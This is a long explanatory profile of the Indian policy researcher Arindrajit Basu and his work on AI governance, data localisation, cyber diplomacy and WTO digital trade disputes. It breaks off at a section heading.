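# Arindrajit Basu on AI governance, geopolitics and the Global South

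## Basu's career and the disputes he writes about

Arindrajit Basu is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher. He studies how states compete over the rules for data, cyberspace and artificial intelligence, and especially what India and other developing countries try to gain. He took a combined arts and law degree at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata, then a master's at the University of Cambridge in public international law, which governs relations between states. His writing deals with closely related subjects such as treaties, trade agreements, UN working groups, and what governments mean when they invoke sovereignty.

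Much of Basu's published work dates from his time at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru. Lawfare's *Arindrajit Basu* page lists him as a research manager there, the Hinrich Foundation's page of the same name lists him as Research Lead, and EU Cyber Direct's lists him as a non-resident research fellow. As Research Lead, he ran CIS's research on data governance and on India's foreign policy for technology. The three profiles are undated, and his 2026 biographies mention CIS only as a former employer.

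Leiden University's page *Arindrajit Basu* listed him in May 2026 as an external, self-funded PhD candidate studying how "swing states" engage with the international order in cyberspace. In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, still listed him as a member of its *Digital Democracy Network*, a group of researchers and activists who write on technology and politics. Both institutions also list a consultancy with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) on digitalisation and human rights.

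In March 2026, the *Arindrajit Basu* page at New America, another Washington think tank, listed him as a non-resident fellow in its Planetary Politics programme. The biography beneath his Carnegie essay of 21 May 2026 omits the fellowship, so it is unclear whether he still holds it. Datasphere's undated *Arindrajit Basu* page also lists a fellowship at Datasphere and past consulting for the UN human rights office.

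CIS gave Basu a modest role in the policy process. It studies digital technology from both academic and policy angles, with programmes on privacy, cybersecurity, telecoms reform, internet governance and access for people with disabilities. Its staff also work directly on policy. According to the Reuters Institute's *Sumandro Chattapadhyay* page, CIS's research director has had policy engagements on open data, digital identity and digital labour. In India such work often happens through public consultations. A ministry or regulator publishes a draft bill or discussion paper and invites written comments by a deadline. Groups like CIS, companies and trade associations submit comments, which the ministry need not adopt. CIS has used the same method abroad. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Arindrajit Basu* page, in April 2020 he posted its comments on the preliminary draft of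 a report by a UN working group on state behaviour in cyberspace.

### The rival positions

Basu's work keeps returning to a small set of positions on who should control the internet and the data that crosses it.

The United States has historically wanted data to move freely across borders. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that American diplomats promoted a lightly regulated internet with open flows of information and *multistakeholder* governance, in which states make rules together with companies, technical experts and civil society. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates domain names, works roughly this way. The arrangement reflected democratic values, he writes, and it also benefited Western companies. A firm that can process an Indian customer's data in Virginia, for instance, does not have to build a data centre in Mumbai.

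The US position has shifted since Basu's older writing. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a strategy of "digital solidarity", under which countries that use technology in ways that respect rights would support one another. A year later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the United States would keep its lead in AI and resist foreign attempts to regulate its technology. Steven Feldstein, the editor, describes the speech in the introduction to Feldstein, Basu and colleagues' *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2025). By Basu's account, the United States retreated further in early 2026, when the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cyber defences. American diplomacy now puts more effort into selling American chips and models.

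The European Union also favours an open internet, and *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) groups its members with the United States for that reason. But the two differ on data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data may leave the Union only under certain conditions, for instance if the destination protects it adequately or the company receiving it signs binding safeguards. A French hospital can send patient records to a processor in India, but the patients must keep their rights over that data.

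China and Russia claim that each government has the authority to decide what enters, leaves and circulates on its national network. China's best-known tool for this is the Great Firewall, the censorship system that blocks foreign content. Basu notes that few countries wanted to copy it at first. China gained influence abroad mostly by selling equipment, including 5G networks and facial recognition systems, through its Digital Silk Road programme. In 2026, Basu argues that Beijing is now also trying to rewrite international norms and build institutions for AI.

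In *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lahmann calls the approach of the United States and its closest intelligence partners "cyber imperialism". He calls that of China, Russia and Iran "cyber-Westphalia", after the 1648 peace associated with state sovereignty. He finds both at odds with prevailing legal views. On this reading, the American camp is not a neutral defender of openness, a point that developing countries often make and that Basu takes seriously.

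### What developing countries claim

*Global South* is a political label, not a strictly geographical one, for developing countries that share grievances about the international order. Which countries belong is disputed. André Barrinha and Basu open *Cyber Diplomacy and the Rise of the "Global South"* (2025) with Xi Jinping's speech at the 2024 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in Kazan, where he praised the rise of the Global South and placed China at its forefront. They still use the term because they think it captures a mood in the developing world about the geopolitics of technology.

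Much of that mood concerns data. *Data sovereignty* is the claim that a state may set the rules for data generated by people within its territory. One way to act on that claim is *data localisation*, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country, or a limit on sending it abroad. A government can claim sovereignty without requiring localisation, for example by letting records leave on condition that its courts can still reach them. Localisation can also be hard to enforce. In Feldstein and colleagues' collection, the Ugandan technology researcher Lillian Nalwoga writes that nine of the sixteen African countries with active subscriptions to the satellite internet service Starlink had localisation requirements. Starlink's ground stations and satellites were outside the continent, so in theory every use of the service broke those rules.

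*Data colonialism* is the charge that foreign technology companies extract value from developing countries' data and return little. A critic might cite a foreign firm that trains a translation system on Indian users' conversations and then sells it to Indian schools. The language has reached official diplomacy. Gateway House, a foreign policy think tank in Mumbai, summarised India's message at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi as an offer of escape from both "digital colonisation" and digital isolation, with India supplying public digital systems and cheap AI models to more than 45 countries. The offer also promotes India's own products.

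Basu has defended the language of sovereignty, which many Western digital rights advocates distrust because authoritarian governments use it too. His essay *Defending the "S Word"* presents it as a possible tool of empowerment. A 2024 podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, discussed the essay alongside digital solidarity, which US officials had proposed as an alternative to digital sovereignty. Yet in 2025 Basu urged the Trump administration to revive digital solidarity. The two positions are consistent if the essay is about what poorer states may fairly claim and the 2025 piece is about what Washington would be wise to offer them. This is an inference, but it fits his habit of appealing to each government's own interests.

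### Where states settle these disputes

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements bind the organization's members, and one government can bring a case against another for breaking them. A localisation law can lead to a trade dispute if it shuts foreign cloud companies out of a market that the government had promised to open. The government can answer that it acted to protect privacy or national security, since WTO law allows exceptions for both, and the dispute is then about how broadly those exceptions apply. New WTO rules normally need consensus, which is one reason some members negotiate among themselves, as a group of them has done on electronic commerce since 2019. Such talks are called *plurilateral*, to distinguish them from *multilateral* talks, which include all members.

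The UN works on security, crime and, lately, AI, but it usually cannot compel anyone. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. UN working groups have produced *cyber norms*, which are agreed but mostly non-binding expectations of how states behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not use a cyber operation to damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. A treaty negotiated at the UN binds only the states that join it. Basu points to a resolution linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty, which China sponsored and the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. The resolution created no enforceable duty, but it put China's preferred terms into a text that no member blocked.

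### India as a swing state

Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and most members are developing countries. Great powers that want the UN to endorse their view of the internet therefore have to win over governments committed to neither the Western nor the Russian and Chinese camp on internet rules. Such a country is called a *swing state*, or "digital decider", if its choices could settle the outcome.

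New America set out a method for applying the idea in its 2018 report on digital deciders. The appendix, *Digital Deciders Methodology*, sorts countries into four clusters: "Sovereign and Controlled", "Global and Open", the deciders, and a remaining group of least developed and small states. A country went into the controlled cluster if Freedom House, an American democracy monitor, rated it "Not Free" and the Economist Intelligence Unit also classed it as authoritarian. Of the UN's 193 members, 27 met both conditions. The test is rough because it uses how free a country's politics are to predict what its internet will look like.

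India shows how rough these groupings are. It is an electoral democracy, so it falls outside the controlled cluster, yet Basu names India and Indonesia as democracies that increasingly use internet shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance, as Iran and Russia do. Both camps think they can win India over, in large part because of this mixture but also because of its size. The country has more than 1.4 billion people and a large technology workforce. In *Cyber Statecraft*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, lists India, Brazil and South Africa among the "middle ground" countries.

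India calls its approach *strategic autonomy*, which means keeping its foreign policy choices free of binding alignment with any great power. It belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, with China and Russia, and to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. Joshi (2026) gives an example from computing in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*. In February 2026 India agreed to host an Emirati-funded supercomputer that will run on American chips, under Indian governance and localisation rules. The deal gives India a say over how the machine operates but leaves it dependent on American suppliers, who by early 2026 had also provided all 38,000 of the specialised processors in the government's AI computing facility.

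A weakness of the swing-state label is that it presents these countries mainly as prizes. Carnegie Endowment's *Cyber Diplomacy in the Middle Ground* series cautions that, however convenient the grouping, each country must be seen as an autonomous actor. Basu's recent writing tends toward the same view. He thinks wholesale alignment with the Chinese and Russian vision is unlikely, and he argues that developing countries should not have to choose between Beijing and Washington. If he is right, the most important swing states may never side with either, and the thing to watch is what they gain from each on a given issue.

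### A dated guide to his writings

Data, trade and cyberspace take up far more of Basu's output than AI does. CIS's website lists thirteen of his posts between February 2019 and October 2022, counting those on a second CIS author page. Going by their titles, six concern cyberspace, three concern trade and two concern AI. The three academic publications that Leiden University lists, from 2023 to 2025, are all on cyber diplomacy or data. The main pieces are these:

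- 2019: a CIS report on data localisation; *Will the WTO Finally Tackle the "Trump" Card of National Security?*, on trade; *We need a better AI vision*; and *India's Role in Global Cyber Policy Formulation*.
- 2020: *The Geopolitics of Cyberspace*, a compendium of CIS research.
- 2021: *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace*, with Irene Poetranto and Justin Lau; and an essay on India's restriction of Chinese apps, in Carnegie Endowment's *Issues on the Frontlines of Technology and Politics* (2021).
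- 2022: *Notes for India as the digital trade juggernaut rolls on*; and a piece on negotiating AI standards for the Indo-Pacific.
- 2023: *Will India Negotiate?*, with Karthik Nachiappan, and *India's "passive" multistakeholder cyber diplomacy*, both book chapters on cyber diplomacy; and *Metaphors for data and the unshackling of digital power asymmetries*, with Amber Sinha.
- 2024: *Back to the territorial state*, with Arun Sukumar, on China and Russia in the UN cybercrime negotiations.
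- 2025: *The China Gambit*, also with Sukumar, on informal American initiatives in data governance; *The United States Should Re-embrace "Digital Solidarity"*; and the article with Barrinha on the Global South.
- 2026: *China's Pivot on Global AI*.

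## Rules for AI in India and in international forums

Basu's main writing on AI policy within India dates from 2018 to 2020, when the government was drawing up its first plans for the technology. In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence with more than 30 recommendations on research, retraining and adoption. Basu praised it as cohesive and robust, but thought it had a serious gap because it discussed privacy and ethics without connecting them to the rights Indians already hold under their Constitution. He proposed to "constitutionalise" AI policy by starting from those rights.

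### What CIS found in Indian government

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) responded to the strategy the same month. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed the strategy's attention to fields such as healthcare and agriculture but found gaps in inclusion, accessibility and governance. Basu was not one of the nine authors. They were worried that the strategy left out defence while India was chairing UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. They also pointed out that it ignored AI's uses for disabled people, which a government task force had listed among its ten domains.

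Basu's research belonged to a series of reports on AI in healthcare, manufacturing, finance and governance, which the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) describes in *Artificial Intelligence in India*. For the governance report, CIS held a roundtable in New Delhi in March 2018 with officials, lawyers, academics and civil society groups. Basu and Hickok (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*, then used press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles to map AI in policing, education, defence, general government services and the courts. They counted a system as AI only if it learned and took part in decisions, and treated machines that repeat a fixed task as automation.

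Most of what Basu and Hickok found was still "on the horizon". They identified 25 government initiatives and either 35 or 38 developers, as the working draft gives both figures. Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka were ahead of other states, and private companies were building most of the technology. Basu and Hickok saw no sign of AI in Indian judges' decisions, but the police had gone further. Delhi's force was working with the Indian space agency on software that maps crime hot spots from helpline calls and satellite images, and Punjab's had an app that matches a photograph of a suspect against digitised criminal records. Nobody had yet assessed how criminals responded to predictive policing in India.

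Press releases and news stories are better evidence of what ministries and police forces planned than of how well their systems worked. Much of Basu and Hickok's discussion of harm therefore relies on evidence from the United States and Britain, where governments had used similar tools for longer. They hoped to add first-hand information later.

### The constitutional argument

Basu makes his case most fully in the essay *We need a better AI vision* (Basu, 2019), which derives a duty of accountability from Article 21 of the Constitution. Under Article 21, the state may take away a person's life or personal liberty only by a procedure established by law. In *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the procedure must be "fair, just and reasonable" and not "fanciful, oppressive or arbitrary". The case began when the government impounded Gandhi's passport and refused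 to give her reasons. The parallel with software is fairly direct, since a person whom a computer system has flagged to the police cannot tell whether the procedure was fair if nobody can explain the flag.

To address this, Basu asks for what he calls explicability, meaning that the developer should be able to explain how certain factors lead to certain outcomes in a given situation. Publishing the code would not be enough, because most of the people affected could not read it. Basu and Hickok take two methods for explaining decisions from the computer science literature. A developer can work out which inputs had the most effect on a decision, or can change one input and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a welfare system rejects a widow's pension claim but accepts an otherwise identical claim with a different address. She can take that evidence to court even though nobody has traced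 the calculations inside the system.

An explanation of one decision may not reveal a pattern across thousands, but the constitutional right to equality can address such patterns. When the Indian government sorts people into groups, courts ask whether an intelligible difference separates those inside a group from those outside it, and whether that difference is rationally connected to the government's purpose. Basu and Hickok would apply this test to any government system that classifies people.

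A system that nobody designed to discriminate is harder to deal with. Basu wrote that the Supreme Court had mostly looked for discrimination on a listed ground, such as religion or caste, and had seldom considered unintended effects. He cited one notable exception, *N.M. Thomas*, a case about reserved promotions in which Justice Mathew preferred a test based on effects. Part of Basu's constitutional argument therefore relied, at the time, on the hope that the Court would give more weight to effects. It did so in March 2021, when it held in *Nitisha v. Union of India* that the army's criteria for permanent commissions indirectly discriminated against women.

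Basu relies on *Puttaswamy*, the judgment in which nine judges recognised privacy as a fundamental right, when he discusses surveillance. The police may intrude on privacy only if a law allows it, the state has a clearly defined aim, and the means restrict rights as little as possible. He thinks facial recognition databases such as Punjab's risk creating a "presumption of criminality" around everyone in them.

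Fundamental rights mainly bind the state, yet companies build most of the state's AI. Basu argues that rights apply in full whenever the state is involved in a public function, whoever wrote the software. The government stays responsible and must pass strict duties on to its private partner. Basu and Hickok suggest doing this by contract, with uniform wording across each sector, basic transparency obligations and continuing evaluation by expert committees. A citizen could then sue the government over a vendor's faulty system, and the government could hold the vendor to the contract. This approach does little about companies that use AI for their own business, but Basu says the state can pass a law that makes private actors comply with constitutional standards.

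Basu also wants the public involved before anything goes wrong. NITI Aayog had invited comments on some documents, but he thought formal consultation was too narrow and wanted civil society groups to audit algorithmic systems themselves. Basu and Hickok recommend an impact assessment for each government system, in which the department reviews its own plan, outside researchers check it and the public can comment. They also suggest a standing review committee, but admit that too much review could bring back the bureaucracy the software was supposed to cut.

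A court can enforce all this, unlike a list of ethical principles. Basu found the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines comprehensive but unconnected to any constitutional law. But Basu and Hickok note that India's courts have a vast backlog, and that an AI system may have changed by the time a judge rules on it. They also recommend alternative dispute resolution.

### Two questions and two examples

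Not every use of AI needs this much scrutiny. Basu gives a short test for choosing where to concentrate in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Arindrajit Basu*, an interview from about 2020. It comes from a paper that he wrote with Hickok and Amber Sinha, also of CIS, and has two questions:

1. Is harm to people either likely or potentially severe?
2. Can existing scientific knowledge reasonably establish how likely or severe it is?

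In the interview, Basu does not say what a regulator should do with each pair of answers. He may mean that a serious harm calls for a specific rule if researchers can measure it, and for a pilot or a delay if nobody can measure it yet. This inference fits his insistence on pilot studies and empirical research.

Basu's favourite example of a good use of AI is advice to farmers. In Andhra Pradesh, Microsoft and a crop research institute, ICRISAT, built a system that estimated the best sowing dates. They had first identified a specific problem, that farmers could not predict the weather well enough. They also found that few farmers had smartphones, so they texted the advice to basic handsets. He sees this as a proper application of the national strategy's "AI+X" idea, in which X is an existing process and AI is added only where it fills a gap.

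The farmers' system still needs scrutiny under the two questions, because a farmer who sows on the wrong date could lose much of a season's income. But researchers can check the advice against rainfall and harvests, and farmers can ignore it. Basu and Hickok would let software do more of the work here than in policing, because it predicts weather rather than human behaviour and farmers do not use it to exercise state power. The evidence that the system benefits farmers is weaker. Basu repeats NITI Aayog's figure of a 10 to 30 per cent rise in yields without saying what the yields were compared with. He also says Karnataka has a similar sowing project, but according to the 2018 report, that state's agreement with Microsoft was for forecasting commodity prices.

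He contrasts this with draft rules for social media that the IT ministry proposed in 2018, which would have required platforms to use "automated tools" to find and remove unlawful content. In his view, the ministry chose AI without studying the problem. It had not considered the cost of such tools, whether moderation software developed in the West would work in Indian languages, or how users could appeal.

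In the second example, a car insurer trains a system on past claims to predict which drivers will cost it money. Cars in crowded inner-city areas with narrow roads get more scratches, so the system learns to charge more for certain postal codes. If minorities are concentrated in those areas, they pay more on average. A careful driver from a minority community may pay more than an equally careful driver elsewhere, even though the system holds no data on religion or ethnicity and nobody at the insurer meant to discriminate.

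By the first question, harm is likely. It could in principle be measured by comparing premiums across communities, but the insurer may have no reason to collect that information, and a single customer cannot. A reasonable counterargument is that the postal code may predict claims accurately, and ignoring it would make drivers elsewhere pay for the difference. Basu would presumably reply that accuracy does not settle whether the result is fair. He wants any Indian law on AI discrimination to cover *disparate impact*, meaning a heavier burden on one group whatever the intention, so that developers have to think about such effects beforehand. His 2019 version of the example used American cities, and he called for studies of Indian cases because so few existed.

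Basu and Hickok want a human to make the final decision when AI systems judge people. Basu's essay gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, in sentencing Eric Loomis. The court reasoned partly that the judge remained free to disagree with the score. Basu thought this reasoning ignored social realities because it assumed that judges would use their discretion to stop the program from entrenching inequality. An Indian police officer who receives a hot-spot map is in much the same position as the judge.

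### A new statute or existing law

In 2019 Basu wrote that India "needs a law" to regulate AI's impact, but in the later interview he said it "possibly needs" one. Both times he rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach and wanted the strictness of regulation to depend on power imbalances and the threat to human dignity. This would mean light regulation for a crop forecast and strict regulation for a police database.

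The government has since decided against a general AI law, at least for now. A committee that the IT ministry (MeitY) appointed in July 2025 wrote the ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee concluded that a separate law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". It preferred that sector regulators, such as the central bank for finance, govern particular uses of AI under existing laws. Companies would adopt voluntary measures, some of which could later become mandatory.

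The committee is close to Basu on several points. Like him, it wants regulation to vary with the use, and it proposes *graded liability*, under which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. One of its seven principles, "Understandable by Design", calls for explanations that users and regulators can follow, which is nearly the same as Basu's explicability, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Under *Maneka Gandhi*, an unfair procedure does not become fair because a better one was technically difficult. Another principle, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority when other things are equal, whereas Basu starts from the rights of vulnerable people.

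The case against a new law is reasonable. AI is changing quickly, so a detailed statute could soon be out of date, and India has limited regulatory capacity. Existing law covers some of the worst misuse. For example, a person who impersonates someone with a deepfake can face charges under the IT Act and the criminal code. Voluntary measures can also produce evidence for better rules later. According to Mondaq's *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation*, the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation so that India could use AI for the common good.

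However, the committee's own findings show that the existing laws need a lot of work. The IT Act dates from 2000, and its term for an online *intermediary* covers search engines and even cyber cafes but fits poorly with a system that writes its own text. The Act's protection for companies that merely carry other people's content probably does not cover many such systems. The committee also relied on the 2023 data protection act, which was not yet in force when it wrote. It warned that AI models that read medical scans could help people find out the sex of a foetus, and asked for a review of the law against sex selection. It left the India-specific framework for assessing risk to be developed later, so the levels of graded liability had not yet been agreed.

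SCC Online's *Human-Centric AI Legislative Framework in India* (2026) argues for a statute. It mainly objects that the guidelines barely explain why existing laws are adequate for a technology so different from earlier ones. This is somewhat unfair, since the committee gives examples of harms those laws cover, but the examples do not show that there are no important gaps. The debate predates the guidelines. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), Mohanty and Sahu compared the views of government, industry and civil society on whether India needed new rules.

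India has some binding rules on AI. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from the government's press office, lists 2026 amendments to the IT rules that deal with deepfakes and other AI-generated content and set faster deadlines for taking it down. It lists new AI laws only as a long-term step. This piecemeal method is compatible with much of what Basu proposed, since he also wanted to adapt existing legal frameworks. But it falls short for the insurance customer, because the committee names discrimination as a risk and tells companies to avoid it, while its guidelines give her no new right to challenge her premium. A short law against disparate impact would give her one without regulating AI in general.

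### Source code and trade agreements

A trade agreement can prevent a government from applying its own laws. In *Sovereignty in a 'Datafied' World*, Basu (2021) raises this problem about clauses on source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program. Developed countries wanted trade rules, including those under negotiation at the WTO, to stop governments from making companies disclose their source code. They argued that forced disclosure would hurt business, and companies do have reason to fear that their code will reach competitors.

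Basu objects that such a clause could also stop a government from examining software for security flaws or for its effects on citizens. Suppose an Indian state buys a foreign system for detecting welfare fraud, and it begins to cut off innocent people. The state may want to require the code from every such vendor before it buys again. Under a strict clause, the vendor's home government could object that this requirement breaks the trade agreement. Basu adds that a ban would make it harder for developing countries to learn from foreign technology. This second reason is more openly about industrial policy and is likely to alarm companies more.

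His argument is in some tension with his earlier point that opening the code does not open the black box. Much of a learning system's behaviour comes from its training data and the numerical values it learns from that data, so an inspector who has only the code may discover little. Inspectors can often learn more by running test cases. But they sometimes need the code too, for instance to find a hidden security flaw, and a broad clause could cover the algorithm as well. A clause that lets an authority demand code confidentially for an investigation would address much of Basu's concern about scrutiny, but not his concern about learning from foreign technology.

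### India's seat at the table

In an early international debate on AI, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, where some states wanted a pre-emptive ban and others strongly opposed one. Basu and Hickok advised India to stay neutral and watch how the technology developed, to preserve its influence over any future rules. But they also wrote that a human should always make the final decision when autonomous weapons are in use, and neutrality made it harder for India to promote that rule abroad.

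In June 2020 India became a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a coalition on AI governance. The other members included the G7 countries, the European Union, South Korea and Singapore, but not China or Russia. Basu observed in 2021 that almost all the other members had endorsed a Japanese-led initiative for the free flow of data that India had refused to join. He could not tell from public information how India planned to shape the partnership, but added that "importantly, it is in the room". He thought such coalitions were useful for exchanging democratic practices and for protecting India's security interests against China. He also thought India was right to stay out when joining meant accepting an outcome fixed in advance, as with the data initiative. India hosted the partnership's summit in New Delhi in December 2023.

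Hosting the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 gave India a larger international audience. The drafting committee had urged the government to deliver "tangible outcomes" as host, and believed that India's approach to AI governance could benefit the rest of the Global South. MeitY's guidelines suggest that poorer countries could build affordable AI services on public digital systems for identity and payments, like those India offered other countries at the summit.

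Initial searches found no essay by Basu on the summit or on the risks of highly advanced AI, so his views on both are unknown. His earlier work contains a warning relevant to India's offer. The 2018 national strategy proposed that India become a "garage" for AI in emerging economies, a place to develop solutions that other countries could use. Basu and Hickok liked the ambition to lead but feared that companies would test harmful systems on Indians and then leave. They wanted a privacy law, protection against discrimination and proof that each project would benefit India. A country that imports an Indian system could reasonably ask India for the same assurances.

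## Data localisation and world trade rules

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered payment companies to store their payments data in India. The government soon proposed wider rules that would have covered almost all personal data. This put India at odds with the United States and most other rich countries, which wanted trade agreements to limit such restrictions. Basu has written about India's domestic rules and the international trade rules it refused to accept.

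### India's rules from 2018 to 2021

WhatsApp, Google Pay and Mastercard opposed the Reserve Bank's order at first, then hurried to comply to stay in the market. In April 2021 the bank barred American Express and Diners Club from issuing new cards because they had not met its requirements, and in July it did the same to Mastercard. In *India's engagement with global trade regimes on cross-border data flows*, a book chapter from about 2022, Basu cites these bans as evidence that the policy was not "empty rhetoric". The bank lifted such restrictions once the companies stored their data in India, according to the Goethe-Institut.

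A committee led by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna proposed a much broader rule in mid-2018. Its draft data protection bill would require companies to keep a live copy of all personal data in India, though most of the data could also go abroad. The government could label some data "critical", which companies would have to process only in India.

The bill that reached Parliament in December 2019 no longer required companies to keep a copy of ordinary personal data in India. They still had to store "sensitive" data, such as health records, in India, but they could also process it abroad under certain conditions, for instance with the person's explicit consent and a contract that protected the person's rights.

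In December 2021 a joint parliamentary committee went further. It wanted the government to secure copies of sensitive and critical data that companies already held abroad, and then to move towards "gradual localisation of all data". It also wanted the planned data protection regulator to consult the government before approving transfers of sensitive data under a contract.

### The Localisation Gambit

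Basu had examined the case for such rules in *The Localisation Gambit*, a March 2019 CIS white paper he wrote with Elonnai Hickok and Aditya Singh Chawla. According to their summary, *Unpacking policy moves for sovereign control of data in India*, they reviewed India's existing and proposed rules, studied 18 countries with localisation requirements, and analysed the positions of 52 companies, politicians, civil society groups and others. They took these positions from public statements and submissions, so the analysis misses private lobbying. Basu later noted that Indian officials hold undocumented meetings with industry.

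The figure of 18 depends on a broad definition of localisation that includes conditions on sending data abroad, so it groups together countries with very different rules. China restricts transfers across the board, Australia keeps certain health data at home, and EU members let personal data leave if the destination protects it. Basu later wrote of "at least" 18 jurisdictions. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, an OECD paper, counted 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of these measures combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. The two counts use different units, so comparing them does not show how fast localisation has grown.

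Basu and colleagues advised the government to decide what it wanted from localisation, then check whether another measure would achieve it better. For example, a special levy could tax foreign companies with no office in India, and stronger competition law could address concerns about the power of Facebook and Google. They also warned that more data centres would give attackers more targets, and that other countries might retaliate by withholding data from Indian start-ups.

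They suggested strict localisation rules only for sectors where local storage brought a clear benefit. Other data could leave India if the destination had equivalent privacy and security safeguards and agreed to share data with Indian investigators under standards set by Indian law. The 2019 bill's rules for sensitive data were fairly close to this model.

In *The Retreat of the Data Localization Brigade* (2020), an essay for The Diplomat, Basu attributed the government's narrowing of the bill largely to American companies and diplomats, not to research like his. In New Delhi, Nick Clegg of Facebook and Sundar Pichai of Google argued against localisation. The US commerce secretary raised it in trade talks, and the secretary of state reportedly considered limiting H-1B work visas for countries that required it.

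The essay described similar retreats in Indonesia and Vietnam. Since 2012 Indonesia had required electronic systems that provided public services to have a data centre in the country. In October 2019 it limited this requirement to public bodies and the operators working for them, and exempted public bodies in banking and finance. Vietnam's 2019 cybersecurity law at first seemed to cover nearly every online business. The security ministry then said a company would have to store data locally only if users had broken Vietnamese law through its service and the company had failed to act or cooperate after a warning.

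*Data securitisation*, a scholarly article on India, also attributes the softer rules to lobbying by foreign governments and companies and their local allies. But lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, since the 2021 committee still asked for stricter rules.

Supporters of localisation had money at stake too. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of Reliance Industries, presented it as a defence against "data colonisation", and Reliance could afford to build data centres. Paytm, an Indian payments company, backed the Reserve Bank's order, although the Chinese company Alibaba and its affiliates owned about 30 per cent of Paytm's parent company. Alibaba already had data centres in India, so a strict rule would have hurt some of its American rivals more. Basu also lists Xilinx among the Chinese supporters, but Xilinx was an American chip maker.

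### Economic value and police evidence

Basu thinks the Indian government had two main reasons for localisation. It wanted Indian companies, citizens and public bodies to gain more of the economic value of Indians' data, and it wanted the police to get evidence faster.

The economic argument for localisation also depends on rules that make companies share data. A server in Mumbai creates work for builders and engineers, but an Indian start-up cannot use the Facebook data stored on it unless India also requires Facebook to share it. A government-appointed committee worked on such rules for non-personal data, based partly on the idea that communities have rights in the data they generate. Basu called the idea noble but of little value until someone defined a community. The committee had suggested that users of ride-hailing apps might be one, although they share no identity or purpose.

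The police have a more specific problem, which is getting evidence from American companies. If a man in Pune blackmails his neighbour through an American company's email service, the crime, the suspect and the victim are all in India, but the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids the company to give the contents of messages directly to foreign police. India therefore has to send a request under its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, and American officials have to obtain a court order that meets US standards. Basu's chapter mentions an off-the-record estimate that this process takes six to eight months.

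Moving the emails to a server in India might not solve this, because the company would still be American. An Indian court could order it to disclose messages that US law forbade it to disclose. Basu admits that localisation does not fully settle the legal conflict, but he defends it partly as a source of pressure that could lead to a fairer arrangement for sharing data. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021) found that some forms of localisation would serve the government's aims far better than others.

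The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, offers a more direct solution by allowing the United States to make agreements under which a foreign country's police can send orders straight to American companies. The partner's laws must protect privacy and civil liberties, so the surveillance reform that Basu wants in India would also help the country qualify.

### The dispute at the WTO

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as a downloaded film, and set up a work programme to discuss electronic commerce. The ban on duties was temporary, but they kept renewing it. The work programme made little progress, partly because developing countries did not want to give up their power to support their own technology industries.

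In December 2017, 71 members started separate talks. By 2021 the talks had 86 participants, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of world trade. Their 2020 draft included limits on data localisation. China and Indonesia joined to influence the rules from inside, although they disagreed with many other participants. India and South Africa stayed out and tried to revive the work programme. They also wanted a review of the ban on duties, which they said cost poorer countries revenue.

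In *The Legal Status of 'Joint Statement Initiatives' and Their Negotiated Outcomes* (2021), the two countries argued that a group of members could not add new rules to the WTO system without the consent of all the others. India told the WTO's General Council in March 2021 that anyone had the right to meet and discuss an issue, but that bringing the results into the WTO required following the organisation's fundamental rules. In July India added that separate codes from the Tokyo Round, a set of trade talks in the 1970s, had made it hard to tell which rules applied to which country, and that members had created the WTO partly to end this confusion.

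In the Hinrich Foundation's *Can the WTO build consensus on digital trade?* (2021), Basu called this position "legally correct". Citing a post by the trade lawyer Nicolas Lamp, *A Historical Perspective on India's and South Africa's Threat* (2021), he argued that Article X of the WTO's founding agreement, which covers amendments, was meant to prevent a small group from negotiating in secret. The participants replied that anyone could join the talks and that "several legally viable pathways" existed. Kanth (2021), in *Proponents fail to respond to challenge over legal status of JSIs*, reported that the participants had dismissed the legal questions.

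Not everyone accepts Basu's verdict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How India Disrupts and Navigates the WTO* says India is wrong to claim that plurilateral deals are illegal. WTO members are free to negotiate in small groups, as India itself said, but they can add a new plurilateral agreement to the WTO's rulebook only by consensus. Basu is right on this narrower point. Opening an agreement to other members does not remove the need for consensus, because an invitation to join does not give them the right to decide whether the WTO should adopt it.

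### Whether India merely obstructs

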